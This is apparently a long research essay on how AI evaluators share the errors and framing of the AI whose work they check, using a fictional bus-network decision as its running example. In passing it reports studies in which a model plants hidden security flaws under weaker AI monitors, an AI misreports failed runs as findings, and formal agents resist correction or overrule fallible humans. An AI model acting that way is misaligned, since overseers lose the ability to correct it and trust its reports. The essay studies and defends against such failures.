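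Giving judges evidence can also lead to errors. When a simple search program chose the passages for the scientific claims, the judges accepted far fewer false claims, but they also accepted only about 30 percent of the true ones, down from about 60 percent. In another test, where the false claims contradicted themselves, judges working from memory accepted 1.3 percent of them, while judges with a reference accepted 13.8 percent, perhaps because they compared each claim with the passage and missed the contradiction within the claim.

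For the bus forecast, the council could give the evaluator anonymised fare-card records that show which boardings belong to one journey. That would probably help more than having more evaluators read the same forecast. But the records help only if whoever compiled them didn't also count each boarding as a trip.

### What a correlated evaluator still catches

AI evaluators can still be useful. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, a second probe exposed about two fifths of the better probe's mistakes by disagreeing with it. If an evaluator caught four of the ten errors an actor had missed in a forecast, the council would have a better forecast.

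The Amazon study is the strongest example of a panel that was useful even though its judges' errors were correlated. Its 21 judges, created by giving each of seven models three sets of instructions, had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge, and it corrected 786 (83 percent) of the 946 wrong labels identified in the study. The correct label was usually clear from the product description, whereas human readers had disagreed about many of Kohli's sentence pairs.

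But that 83 percent leaves out most of the errors the panel shared with the program that wrote the labels. Experts reviewed every case in which the panel disagreed with a label, but only a sample of 400 of the 11,310 cases in which it agreed. From that sample, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 2.37 percent of the labels the panel agreed with were wrong, or about 270 further errors. With those errors included, the panel corrected about 65 percent of the wrong labels. That is still a good result, given that the judging cost $290.50 in total.

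An evaluator can also have a different job from the actor even when both are the same model. Kenton and colleagues used one model as both solver and critic, and the critic still improved the training because it was rewarded for finding faults. Most studies of correlated errors ask each model for a simple verdict, so they may underestimate what a model can find when it is rewarded for finding faults. However, Gorbett and colleagues used claims from fixed datasets, and they suspect errors may be more correlated when a model judges text written by another model.

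The council benefits from a partly independent evaluator if it corrects the four errors the evaluator found and keeps checking the forecast. But if it stops checking because the evaluator approved everything else, it may be less likely to find the other six errors than before.

It could instead spend some of its checking time on claims that both evaluators accepted. Gorbett and colleagues ranked such claims by how close either probe had come to rejecting them. With logistic probes, 23.2 percent of the claims in the tenth closest to rejection were false, compared with 10.2 percent of all the accepted claims. A more accurate probe was even better at finding the errors that two weaker probes shared.

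### Measuring shared mistakes takes an answer key

Researchers must know that an answer is wrong before they can count it as a shared mistake. Kim and colleagues used benchmark answers, Kohli used the majority view of 100 people, and Zhou and Lin knew which statements they had falsified. The consistency floor doesn't require an answer key, but it does require pairs of claims where exactly one is true.

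Answer keys can be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors that benchmarks had inherited from older datasets, including mistakes in the key to MMLU-Pro, one of the tests Goel and colleagues used. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they appear to share an error. This affects the results for accurate models most. If 2 percent of a key is wrong, it can explain at most one in 20 of the apparent mistakes of a model marked wrong on 40 percent of questions, but up to one in five for a model marked wrong on 10 percent. Faulty keys may therefore account for some of the rise in similarity among capable models. Nobody has measured how much, but they can't explain Zhou and Lin's results, because Zhou and Lin created the false statements themselves.

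Human labels can be wrong too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that when the true label is uncertain, researchers blame the model for some errors that the annotators made.

When the goal is unsettled, there may be no correct label to be uncertain about. If the actor and the evaluator both prefer plan A, nobody can record this as a shared mistake, because no answer key lists plan B as better and preferring A involves no contradiction. These measurements would also miss any consideration that both systems left out.

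## Can an evaluator's approval merely repeat the actor's framing?

Suppose the actor compares the bus plans by daily trips and coverage, and recommends plan B. The evaluator checks every forecast and approves. Neither system mentions that the last bus leaves at 9 p.m., or that many of plan B's stops are on unlit roads.

Another fictional plan, D, has late buses and a streetlight at every stop. It carries 78,000 trips a day and puts 85 percent of residents near a stop. Plan B does better on both measures, so an evaluator that looks only at trips and coverage will reject plan D however it weights them, just as it rejects plan C. Its arithmetic will be correct, but a nurse who finishes work at midnight may think plan D is the only one that helps.

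An evaluator can end up with the actor's framing by three routes:

- The actor's report tells the evaluator how to read the task. The evaluator compares trips and coverage because the report does.
- Both systems learned the same default criteria from similar training. The evaluator would have compared trips and coverage even if it had never seen the report.
- The council formed its own view by reading the actor's report. It then writes the evaluator's rubric, or checks the evaluator's verdict, in the actor's terms.

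### What the actor's report does to an evaluator

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An evaluator that accepted this interpretation could confirm the 22 percent figure and approve the report.

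Evaluators pick up ideas from what they read. The language models in Szymanski and colleagues' study took criteria from the answers, and AuditBench's investigators formed suspicions from Petri's summaries.

A confident report doesn't necessarily win approval. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied *procedural traces*, the steps an actor says it took, whether or not it took them. Five models acted as overseers on 19 tasks. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer saw the candidates, some customer reviews and a recommendation that either met every criterion or failed exactly one. When the recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews always showed why.

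The researchers kept all of this fixed and varied the trace. Some overseers saw no trace, some saw a four-step summary, and some saw a detailed walkthrough of each criterion. A fourth version added a claim to have rechecked one particular criterion, and whenever the recommendation was wrong, that was the criterion it broke.

An overseer may reject more work because it sees faults better or because it has become more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates the two:

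d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of flawed recommendations the overseer rejects, and F is the share of correct ones it rejects. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the overseer is better at telling good work from bad, and a lower c means it rejects more readily. These are the pooled results when the reviews carried no label saying which restaurant they described:

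| Trace | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the recheck claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Detailed traces made the overseers more likely to reject work but hardly changed their ability to spot flaws. The effect was concentrated in three open models. One of them, a Qwen model, rejected 96 percent of correct recommendations, up from 58 percent. Two Claude Opus models barely changed.

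About 60 percent of the overseer's false rejections included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews removed that objection and many of the false rejections. But even with labels, the three open models rejected more correct work as the traces grew more detailed.

This is good evidence against the crudest version of the objection, in which an evaluator approves anything with a confident explanation. However, the user had already listed the criteria, so no trace could change what counted as a good restaurant. The council has listed no criteria, so the actor can supply them in its report. The restaurant evaluator could also always see the evidence against a bad recommendation, whereas the evaluator of the bus plans may have no data on streetlights.

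### Shared defaults

Hiding the report won't help if the evaluator would have chosen the same criteria anyway. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are when there is no single right one. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that two answers with the same meaning would have a similarity score close to 1.

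Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of this similarity to the subject and format that two answers to the same request share even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared subject and format do not explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 percent of them included a river. Neither study compared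 the models with people, who may use river metaphors just as often.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each answer in a large set. AI judges matched the human ratings less well when people's preferences differed, even if the answers were of similar quality overall. AI judges may therefore be less reliable for a council whose members disagree about what they want.

Similar metaphors don't prove that models leave out the same considerations. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) provides a more direct example. In it, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect doesn't exist), which people do more freely. If one of these models proposed ideas and another ranked them, the ranking could be excellent and still contain no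 null hypothesis. But reasoning models explored a wider range of ideas than other models, so shared defaults may weaken in some respects as models improve.

Choosing a question also seems harder for AI than answering one well. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produce better-designed studies than a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions. An evaluator with the same strength and weakness could improve the council's comparison of trips and coverage without noticing that the comparison was too narrow.

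### Judges that prefer their own work

A model that writes according to its own idea of a good answer may also judge by that idea. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could recognise their own news summaries and favoured them. Wataoka and colleagues later found that GPT-4 strongly favoured its own output, and that AI judges rated predictable, familiar text more highly than people did. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still show the bias.

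Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. The researchers measured self-preference by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge:

self-preference = average place given by the other seven judges − place given by the answer's own author

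All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The study's figures for three of them work out as follows:

| Model | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the others gave them | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself first, which was mostly justified because the other judges usually rated it best too. The small Qwen model ranked itself near the bottom, but still slightly too high.

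Revealing the authors' names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. Without the rubric, the bias was still 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The judges were probably responding to something in the answers, such as their style or kind of evidence.

This measure can't detect a preference that all the judges share, because a shared preference cancels out when one judge is compared with the rest. For example, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. Longer answers may be more useful to doctors, or all eight models may overvalue length. Ansari and colleagues can't yet tell which, because their physician review is incomplete. Two systems that both ignored night-time safety would also show no self-preference on that point.

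*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other capable judges favoured other models' answers over their own. It also found no significant link between the quality of a model's answers and the size of its bias, so a developer can't assume that a better model will be a fairer judge.

AI judges may also favour AI work over human work. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alvarez-Arenas and others that found signs of this preference when AI judged clinical answers. The preference seemed to depend mostly on an answer's length and language, and in one experiment long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. If the council's evaluator preferred an AI's plan to a better one from the city's engineers, the council would see only its verdict.

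### A fault with no place on the form

An evaluator may notice a consideration and still leave it out of its verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, tested for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored each test conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its service. The judge could also write a note about a suspected bug.

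Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems. The rubric had no category for half of them, such as failures to keep track of the customer's cart or handle allergies safely. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy partway through an order and then asked to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would have checked the cart for dairy first, but the judge classified the problem as one of "brand voice".

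That was typical. The judge wrote notes on 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those described faults in the cart or order confirmation. It scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None reached the release gate, the pass-or-fail check that could block the agent.

The missing categories explain only part of this failure, because the gate was not connected to the judge's scores. It responded only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. A new category called "allergies" would have classified the fault correctly, but the gate still would not have acted on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend adding the categories and connecting them to the gate. They studied one agent in conversations designed to be difficult, so the proportions may be very different for other agents or in ordinary conversations.

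A clean record from a gate like this says almost nothing about quality. If a gate's accuracy is known, a standard formula estimates the true rate of faults from the rate it reports:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of faulty conversations the gate catches, and specificity is the share of sound ones it passes. If a gate catches 20 percent of the faults and never raises a false alarm, a reported fault rate of 10 percent implies a true rate of 50 percent. But if the gate reports no faults, the estimated true rate is also zero. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects.

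The council could make the same mistake with a rubric that has one score for trips and another for coverage. An evaluator that noticed the unlit stops would have to fit them into one of those scores, so it might take two points off plan B's coverage score. The council would see 93 instead of 95 without learning the reason.

### When the council has already read the report

The council can overrule its evaluator, but its own judgement may also come from the actor. If members first learned about the plans from the actor's report, they may ask whether the evaluator checked the trips and the coverage, and be satisfied that it did. The actor, the evaluator and the council would then all agree because of that report.

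People find it hard to judge a long, polished report on its merits. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser, and let well-written wrong answers pass.

The council can also learn from the report. Members may have come to care about coverage because the report accurately explained who has no bus service. The risk is that they agree with the report before considering any other way to compare the plans. They could guard against this by listing their own concerns before they read it.

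People's framings aren't neutral either. The scientists in Evans's study rewarded ideas that resembled their own. But a councillor who waits for the night bus will probably frame the problem differently than the actor does.

### Hiding the report, restating the task and asking what is missing

One remedy is to hide the actor's explanation from the evaluator. In a test by Chen and colleagues, overseers who saw no trace wrongly rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations, compared with 60 percent for those who saw a detailed trace. They also missed 1.4 percent of the flawed recommendations, while those who saw a detailed trace missed none. If half the work is flawed, hiding the trace is better unless accepting a flawed recommendation is more than about 15 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one (21 ÷ 1.4).

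That test used settled criteria, so it shows how hiding an explanation affects error-checking, but not whether hiding it frees an evaluator from the actor's framing. The work itself can also convey that framing. A table of three plans with columns for trips and coverage can lead an evaluator to compare the plans on those two measures, even without an explanation.

The evaluator could also restate the task in its own words before it sees any of the actor's work. Szymanski and colleagues' results support this order, because the models' criteria moved towards the answers once the models had read them. Restating the task first addresses the influence of the actor's report, but not the defaults that the evaluator and actor share. Asking the same model several times may not add much, since Jiang and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same request usually had an average similarity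 above 0.8. Giving the evaluator a different role may not help much either. In Evans's study, telling AI evaluators to judge as scientists brought only marginal gains.

Asking directly what the actor left out is more promising. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made models' answers more diverse. Their models' less common metaphors, such as a glacier or a candle, had already appeared under the ordinary prompt. A model may likewise be able to identify people's worry about walking home in the dark, but include it only when someone asks what is missing.

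However, a diverse list of omissions may include many irrelevant ones. The evaluator might return fifty, from engine noise to the colour of the buses, and the council would have to decide which ones mattered. The list could also miss a local fact, such as the lights on one main road having been broken since spring. And if the release decision depends only on the scores for trips and coverage, even a good list will have no more effect than the judge's notes about allergies.

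### Giving the actor a different reading of the goal

The council can also test for a repeated framing directly, by changing the actor's reading of the goal and seeing whether the evaluator approves that too. The check has four steps:

1. The council gives the evaluator its original request, "serve residents better", and the same data on every plan, including timetables and street lighting.
2. It privately tells the actor to read the request in one of three ways: as more trips and coverage, as safer journeys at night, or as faster journeys for visitors staying in hotels.
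3. The actor recommends a plan that fits its reading and writes a report arguing that this plan serves residents best.
4. A fresh copy of the evaluator reads one report and approves or rejects the recommendation. The council repeats this many times for each reading.

The reading about visitors is a control. Visitors aren't residents, so an evaluator that pays attention to the request should reject it. The results might look like this (the figures are fictional):

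| Evaluator | Approves when the actor pursues trips and coverage | Approves when it pursues night safety | Approves when it pursues visitors' journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Y | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Z | 90% | 15% | 5% |

The ratio of two approval rates shows how much an approval should change the odds about which reading the actor used. For evaluator X every ratio is 1, so its approval only repeats the actor's framing and gives the council no evidence about the reading.

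Evaluator Y's approval multiplies the odds that the actor pursued trips and coverage rather than visitors' journeys by 18 (90 ÷ 5). It doesn't change the odds that the actor pursued trips and coverage rather than night safety. So Y can catch a misreading, but its approval of plan B doesn't mean that trips and coverage were the right things to compare. While the goal is unsettled, Y can reasonably accept both readings, provided the council knows how little Y's approval establishes.

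The council never ruled out night safety, so Evaluator Z, which looks the most discerning, must have got its preference for trips and coverage from somewhere else, probably its training. If the actor learned the same preference, Z will approve the actor's usual plans for reasons that have nothing to do with the council.

To see how much the actor's report contributes to evaluator Y's approval, the council could also show Y plan D and the data without the report. If approval fell from 90 to 20 percent, the report's argument must have made the difference, because the data were the same. The report may still have improved Y's judgment by pointing out a fact about the lighting that Y had overlooked. The council could run a similar test on itself by having different members read different reports first.

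The check compares an evaluator's verdicts with one another, so it needs no answer key, but it does need reports of similar quality, which may be hard to get. Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour, so a weak report on night safety could make Y look like Z. Someone also has to think of night safety before the actor can pursue it. The council would do better to collect alternative readings from night-bus drivers, hospital staff and residents than to ask another AI for them.

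## What can AI evaluators judge while the goal is still open?

A council that can't choose between trips and coverage still wants accurate forecasts, has a budget, and would take more of both if it could. An evaluator can judge work on these settled points and leave the open question to the council.

### Rejecting options that lose on everything

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Plans A and B both dominate plan C, so an evaluator can reject C without choosing between A and B.

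Dominance becomes rarer as criteria are added. Suppose two options score at random on k independent criteria. Each has a (1/2)ᵏ chance of winning on all of them, so the chance that one dominates the other is:

2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ

| Criteria (k) | Chance that one of two options dominates the other | Options left, on average, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 25% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 6% | 8.1 |

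An evaluator could expect to throw out seven of ten random plans with two criteria, but only two with five. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) gives the same formula and adds that dominance is more common when the criteria tend to rise together and less common when they conflict. Trips and coverage compete for the same buses, so the council can expect few easy rejections.

Rejections also depend on which criteria are on the list. Plan B no longer dominates plan D once late buses and lit stops are added as criteria, so an evaluator should state the criteria behind each rejection.

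Partial agreement can narrow the field further, even if the members don't settle on an exact weight. If they all accept that ridership deserves no more than half the weight, plan B wins, because plan A overtakes it only when ridership's weight reaches about 0.56.

### Checking facts and agreed limits

The council has also accepted some limits, such as its budget and the legal maximum for drivers' hours. An evaluator can fail a plan that breaks one of these limits, but it should first check that the council accepted that limit.

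Checking a fact can sometimes remove the need to weigh one goal against another. Suppose plan A's passengers change buses far more often than plan B's, and correcting the double count cuts A's forecast to 78,000 trips but leaves B's at 80,000. Plan B is then better on both ridership and coverage, so the council no longer has to decide what a point of coverage is worth. An evaluator can work out in advance which errors would be large enough to settle the comparison, so the council knows where to focus its checks. Here, plan A's forecast would have to be more than 25 percent too high.

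### Scoring each criterion separately

An evaluator needs weights to produce a single total, but it can report trips and coverage separately without any.

In public rankings of language models, a model's overall rank can differ widely from its rank on a particular kind of task. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers. About 30 percent of the prompts concerned programming or AI, so the overall ranking leaned towards what programmers want. None of the eight Claude models reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics.

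The researchers then built an interface that lets users choose which kinds of prompts matter to them, weight them and see how the ranking changes. Ten people with experience of AI models used it to pick a model for a particular job. One person, who wanted a model for teaching mathematics, removed topics too advanced for the students. Another ignored a model's 100 percent win rate because it came from very few votes. Several read individual prompts to check that a category's contents matched its name.

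The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that anyone chose a better model. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may set weights that reflect narrow objectives or their organisation's biases. But the council could use a similar tool to see which plan ranks first as members change the weights, and they would know that they had set the weights themselves.

Separate scores can still influence the council. A report with four rows about ridership and one about coverage will make ridership look more important, even if nobody adds up the rows.

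### Preferring steps that the council can undo

When nobody knows which plan is right, it helps to start with a plan the council can reverse. Suppose the wrong network would cost the city $10 million a year, by whatever standard the council eventually adopts. If the council commits to a network for ten years, a mistake costs $100 million. If it leases the buses and pays $15 million to switch after one year, a mistake costs $25 million. An evaluator can make this comparison without knowing which network is wrong.

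*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a mathematical version of this argument. No single course of action does well under every possible objective, but an agent can limit how badly it does in the worst case by keeping its steps reversible, if someone can later redirect it to the true objective. However, the paper also notes that perfect correction is unrealistic and that an agent may act to avoid being corrected.

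A step may also be reversible for the council but not for residents. Someone who sells their car because plan B put a stop outside their house can't easily undo the sale when the council switches to plan A. An evaluator that calls plan B reversible has decided whose losses to count, so it should list what the council could and couldn't restore.

### Keeping the agent unsure of its objective

Developers can also build uncertainty about the goal into the AI itself. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot share an objective that only the human knows, and the robot learns about it from the human's behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a version in which the robot can carry out its proposed action, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then approves the action or switches the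 robot off.

Suppose a proposal is worth 10 if it suits the council and −10 if it doesn't, while doing nothing is worth 0. These are the robot's expected results:

| Robot's confidence that the proposal suits the council | Act | Defer to a council that never errs | Defer to a council that errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

A robot that is 60 percent confident should defer to either council, the perfect one or the one that makes mistakes. At 95 percent, it should still defer to the perfect council, but it does better by overruling the other. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot will always stay under the supervision of a fully rational human. They also prove that a robot will stay under the supervision of a human who makes mistakes only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what the human wants.

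Most assistance games assume that the human can rank any two options. Benavoli and colleagues instead let the human judge by several standards at once, so the human can choose more than one option. Given plans A and C, the council would choose A, and given A and B, it would choose both. In a simulated example with 60 options, their method recovered two hidden standards from 100 such choices.

Forcing people to pick one option produces misleading data. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people who must choose between options they can't compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently each time. Jung and colleagues found a similar problem on LMArena, even though the site allowed ties. When the prompt was only a greeting such as "hi there", people picked a winner 79 percent of the time, although the answers often barely differed.

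*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same caution to written instructions. In its example, an engineer called Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She tests it in places with only grass and dirt paths and never thinks about lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava.

Their robot treats the stated reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that:

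P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true reward the robot would earn in the test places by following the stated reward. β is how skilled the robot assumes Alice is. Since the test places had no lava, a true reward that heavily penalises lava fits her instructions as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore considers both possible and plans for the worst case. In simulations, it entered lava less often than a robot that simply followed the stated reward.

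Similarly, the council may have asked for more trips after looking only at weekday timetables. Its request would then be little evidence of what it wants for night buses, so an evaluator should flag a plan that scraps them instead of assuming that the council doesn't mind.

### Who writes the list of possible goals?

The main objection to these methods is that someone has to choose the set of objectives that the AI considers possible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) formally states the usual assumption that the human knows the objective and that it belongs to a given set. An undecided council doesn't yet know its objective, and the set may leave out the standard the council eventually adopts.

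Suppose every objective on the robot's list is some mixture of trips and coverage. All of them rank plan B above plan D. If the council votes for D because of its late buses, the robot has to treat the vote as a mistake. Since it is certain that B is better, it no longer has a reason to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) re-examines how far such systems accept correction when their model of the human's reward can be wrong.

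Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that their method can't work well unless the robot's list includes something close to the true reward. The robot can also misread people if it is wrong about which options they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a worst case in which the robot becomes more confident in the opposite of what the person wants. If the council chose hourly buses because nothing more frequent was available, a robot that assumed more frequent buses were available might conclude that the council dislikes frequent service.

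An evaluator could treat a surprising vote as a sign that its list of criteria is incomplete, which would at least prompt it to ask the council a question. But the vote wouldn't show what was missing, and a list that was complete in March might be incomplete by June, since people's criteria can change as they read the plans.

### Becoming more cautious after harm

An evaluator may not need a list of goals if it can measure how far a proposal departs from a safe default. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a procedure that adjusts an agent's caution as it works:

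1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each one is. One of them is a safe default, such as doing nothing.
2. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also score every action.
3. Each action gets a penalty, which is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ is the current level of caution.
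5. Someone observes whether the action did harm, and λ goes up or down.

The adjustment in the last step is:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Harm is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, α is the rate of harm people will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α at 5 percent and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. The agent therefore needs 19 harmless actions to return to its earlier level of caution.

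Overman and Bayati prove that after N actions, the average rate of harm is at most:

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) ÷ N

λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ̄ is a level at which the agent always picks the default. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the extra term is 11 ÷ N. The guarantee is then worthless after ten actions, but after a thousand it limits harm to 6.1 percent.

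In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems, with the quick fix as the default. In about half the cases, the researchers told the model to hide a security flaw in its most thorough fix. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the fixes without being told what kind of flaw to expect.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
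|---|---|---|
| Always use the quick fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Tolerate 5% harm | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Tolerate 25% harm | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The procedure kept harm close to the chosen rate, but the agent solved many fewer problems than it could have done without oversight.

The method is attractive when the goal is open because the overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. However, the proof assumes that the default never does harm, that the overseers always score other actions differently from the default, and that someone can observe harm, even if with some delay or random error. Somebody also has to define harm and set α, and these choices are part of the goal. The method controls a long-run average, so Overman and Bayati consider it poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

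The council picks a bus network once, so the guarantee wouldn't help it choose between plans A and B. The guarantee could help an AI that adjusts the timetable every day, if the council agreed that leaving passengers stranded was a harm and kept the existing timetable as the default. But the existing timetable can also leave passengers stranded, and then the proof would not apply.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

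An evaluator can also hand people the cases it finds difficult. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence.

On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for a majority vote of human raters. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI therefore improved the overall result:

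| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

Search results and quotations, shown without the AI's verdict, helped raters most. People who saw the verdict along with the AI's reasoning relied on it too much and did worse when the AI was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, even this evidence no longer helped them.

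This success has been hard to repeat on other tasks in newer studies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 percentage points from combining people with AI. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which cases people should judge.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more room for improvement in October. Across 3,957 items, people were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7 percent. Always picking the right one of the two would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 percent. But the methods they tested for choosing between them did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. People who saw the AI's top three answers also corrected fewer of its mistakes. On the questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 36.7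 percent for people without help. (The comparison was observational, so other differences may explain part of the gap.)

All three studies had correct answers to measure against. When the goal is open, an evaluator's confidence is an even worse guide to which decisions people should make. An evaluator trained to favour busy routes may be very confident that plan A is better, but it should still send the choice to the council because the council hasn't set the priority.

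Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. That gives the council the authority to choose, but it doesn't mean the council already has an answer.

### What caution costs

Delay has a downside even when the goal is unsettled. If the city runs plan C now, switching to either A or B would add at least 5,000 trips a day and two percentage points of coverage. Three more months of debate would forgo about 450,000 trips. The council could switch to whichever of A and B is easier to undo, then continue the debate.

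Cautious methods also tend to favour the status quo. Overman and Bayati's penalty rises by the same amount whether an overseer thinks a proposal is much better or much worse than the default. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that planning for the worst case requires a point of comparison. If that point is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. They note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. A cautious evaluator could likewise reject a new kind of bus service just because the council had never discussed it.

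Human review also takes up people's attention. Judging the 280 uncertain sentences took about 60 hours of work at the pace of Jain and colleagues' raters, because several people rated each one. A council can't give that much time to hundreds of small questions, and if it tries, members may start approving proposals without reading them.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) treats attention as something to ration. At each step, an AI either acts or asks, while a person either trusts or oversees it. The person can correct the AI only if it asks while the person is overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that, under conditions that tie the two sides' incentives together and make asking a burden, the AI can't benefit from acting alone more often if doing so harms the person. To meet these conditions, designers would have to set how burdensome asking is and what the penalties are, which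 again requires someone to say what counts as a violation.

The council could make fewer decisions by ruling on types of question instead of individual cases. For example, it could let the AI move any stop by up to 100 metres and review only larger moves.

### What has to go back to the council

Some decisions should return to the council however capable the evaluator is:

- choosing between options when neither dominates the other and the agreed limits don't settle the matter
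- adding or removing a criterion or a limit
- taking a step that would be hard to undo
- deciding what counts as harm and how much of it to tolerate

At that point, the evaluator should show the council what it would be choosing. For plans A and B, a page might look like this (the switching costs are fictional):

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Residents near a stop | 70% | 95% |
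| What choosing it implies | A point of coverage is worth less than 800 trips | A point of coverage is worth more than 800 trips |
| What would make it lose on both measures | A forecast below 80,000 trips | Coverage below 70% |
| Cost of switching to the other plan after a year | $15 million | $9 million |

The page should also list the rejected plans and the criteria used to reject them. A member who sees that plan D was rejected on trips and coverage, and that nobody scored it for night safety, can ask for it to be reconsidered. The evaluator should say who proposed each criterion and what harm another month of delay would do.

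Jain and colleagues' results suggest giving the council the evidence before any recommendation, or leaving the recommendation out. But their raters were checking facts, and nobody has tested whether presenting evidence this way also helps people set priorities.
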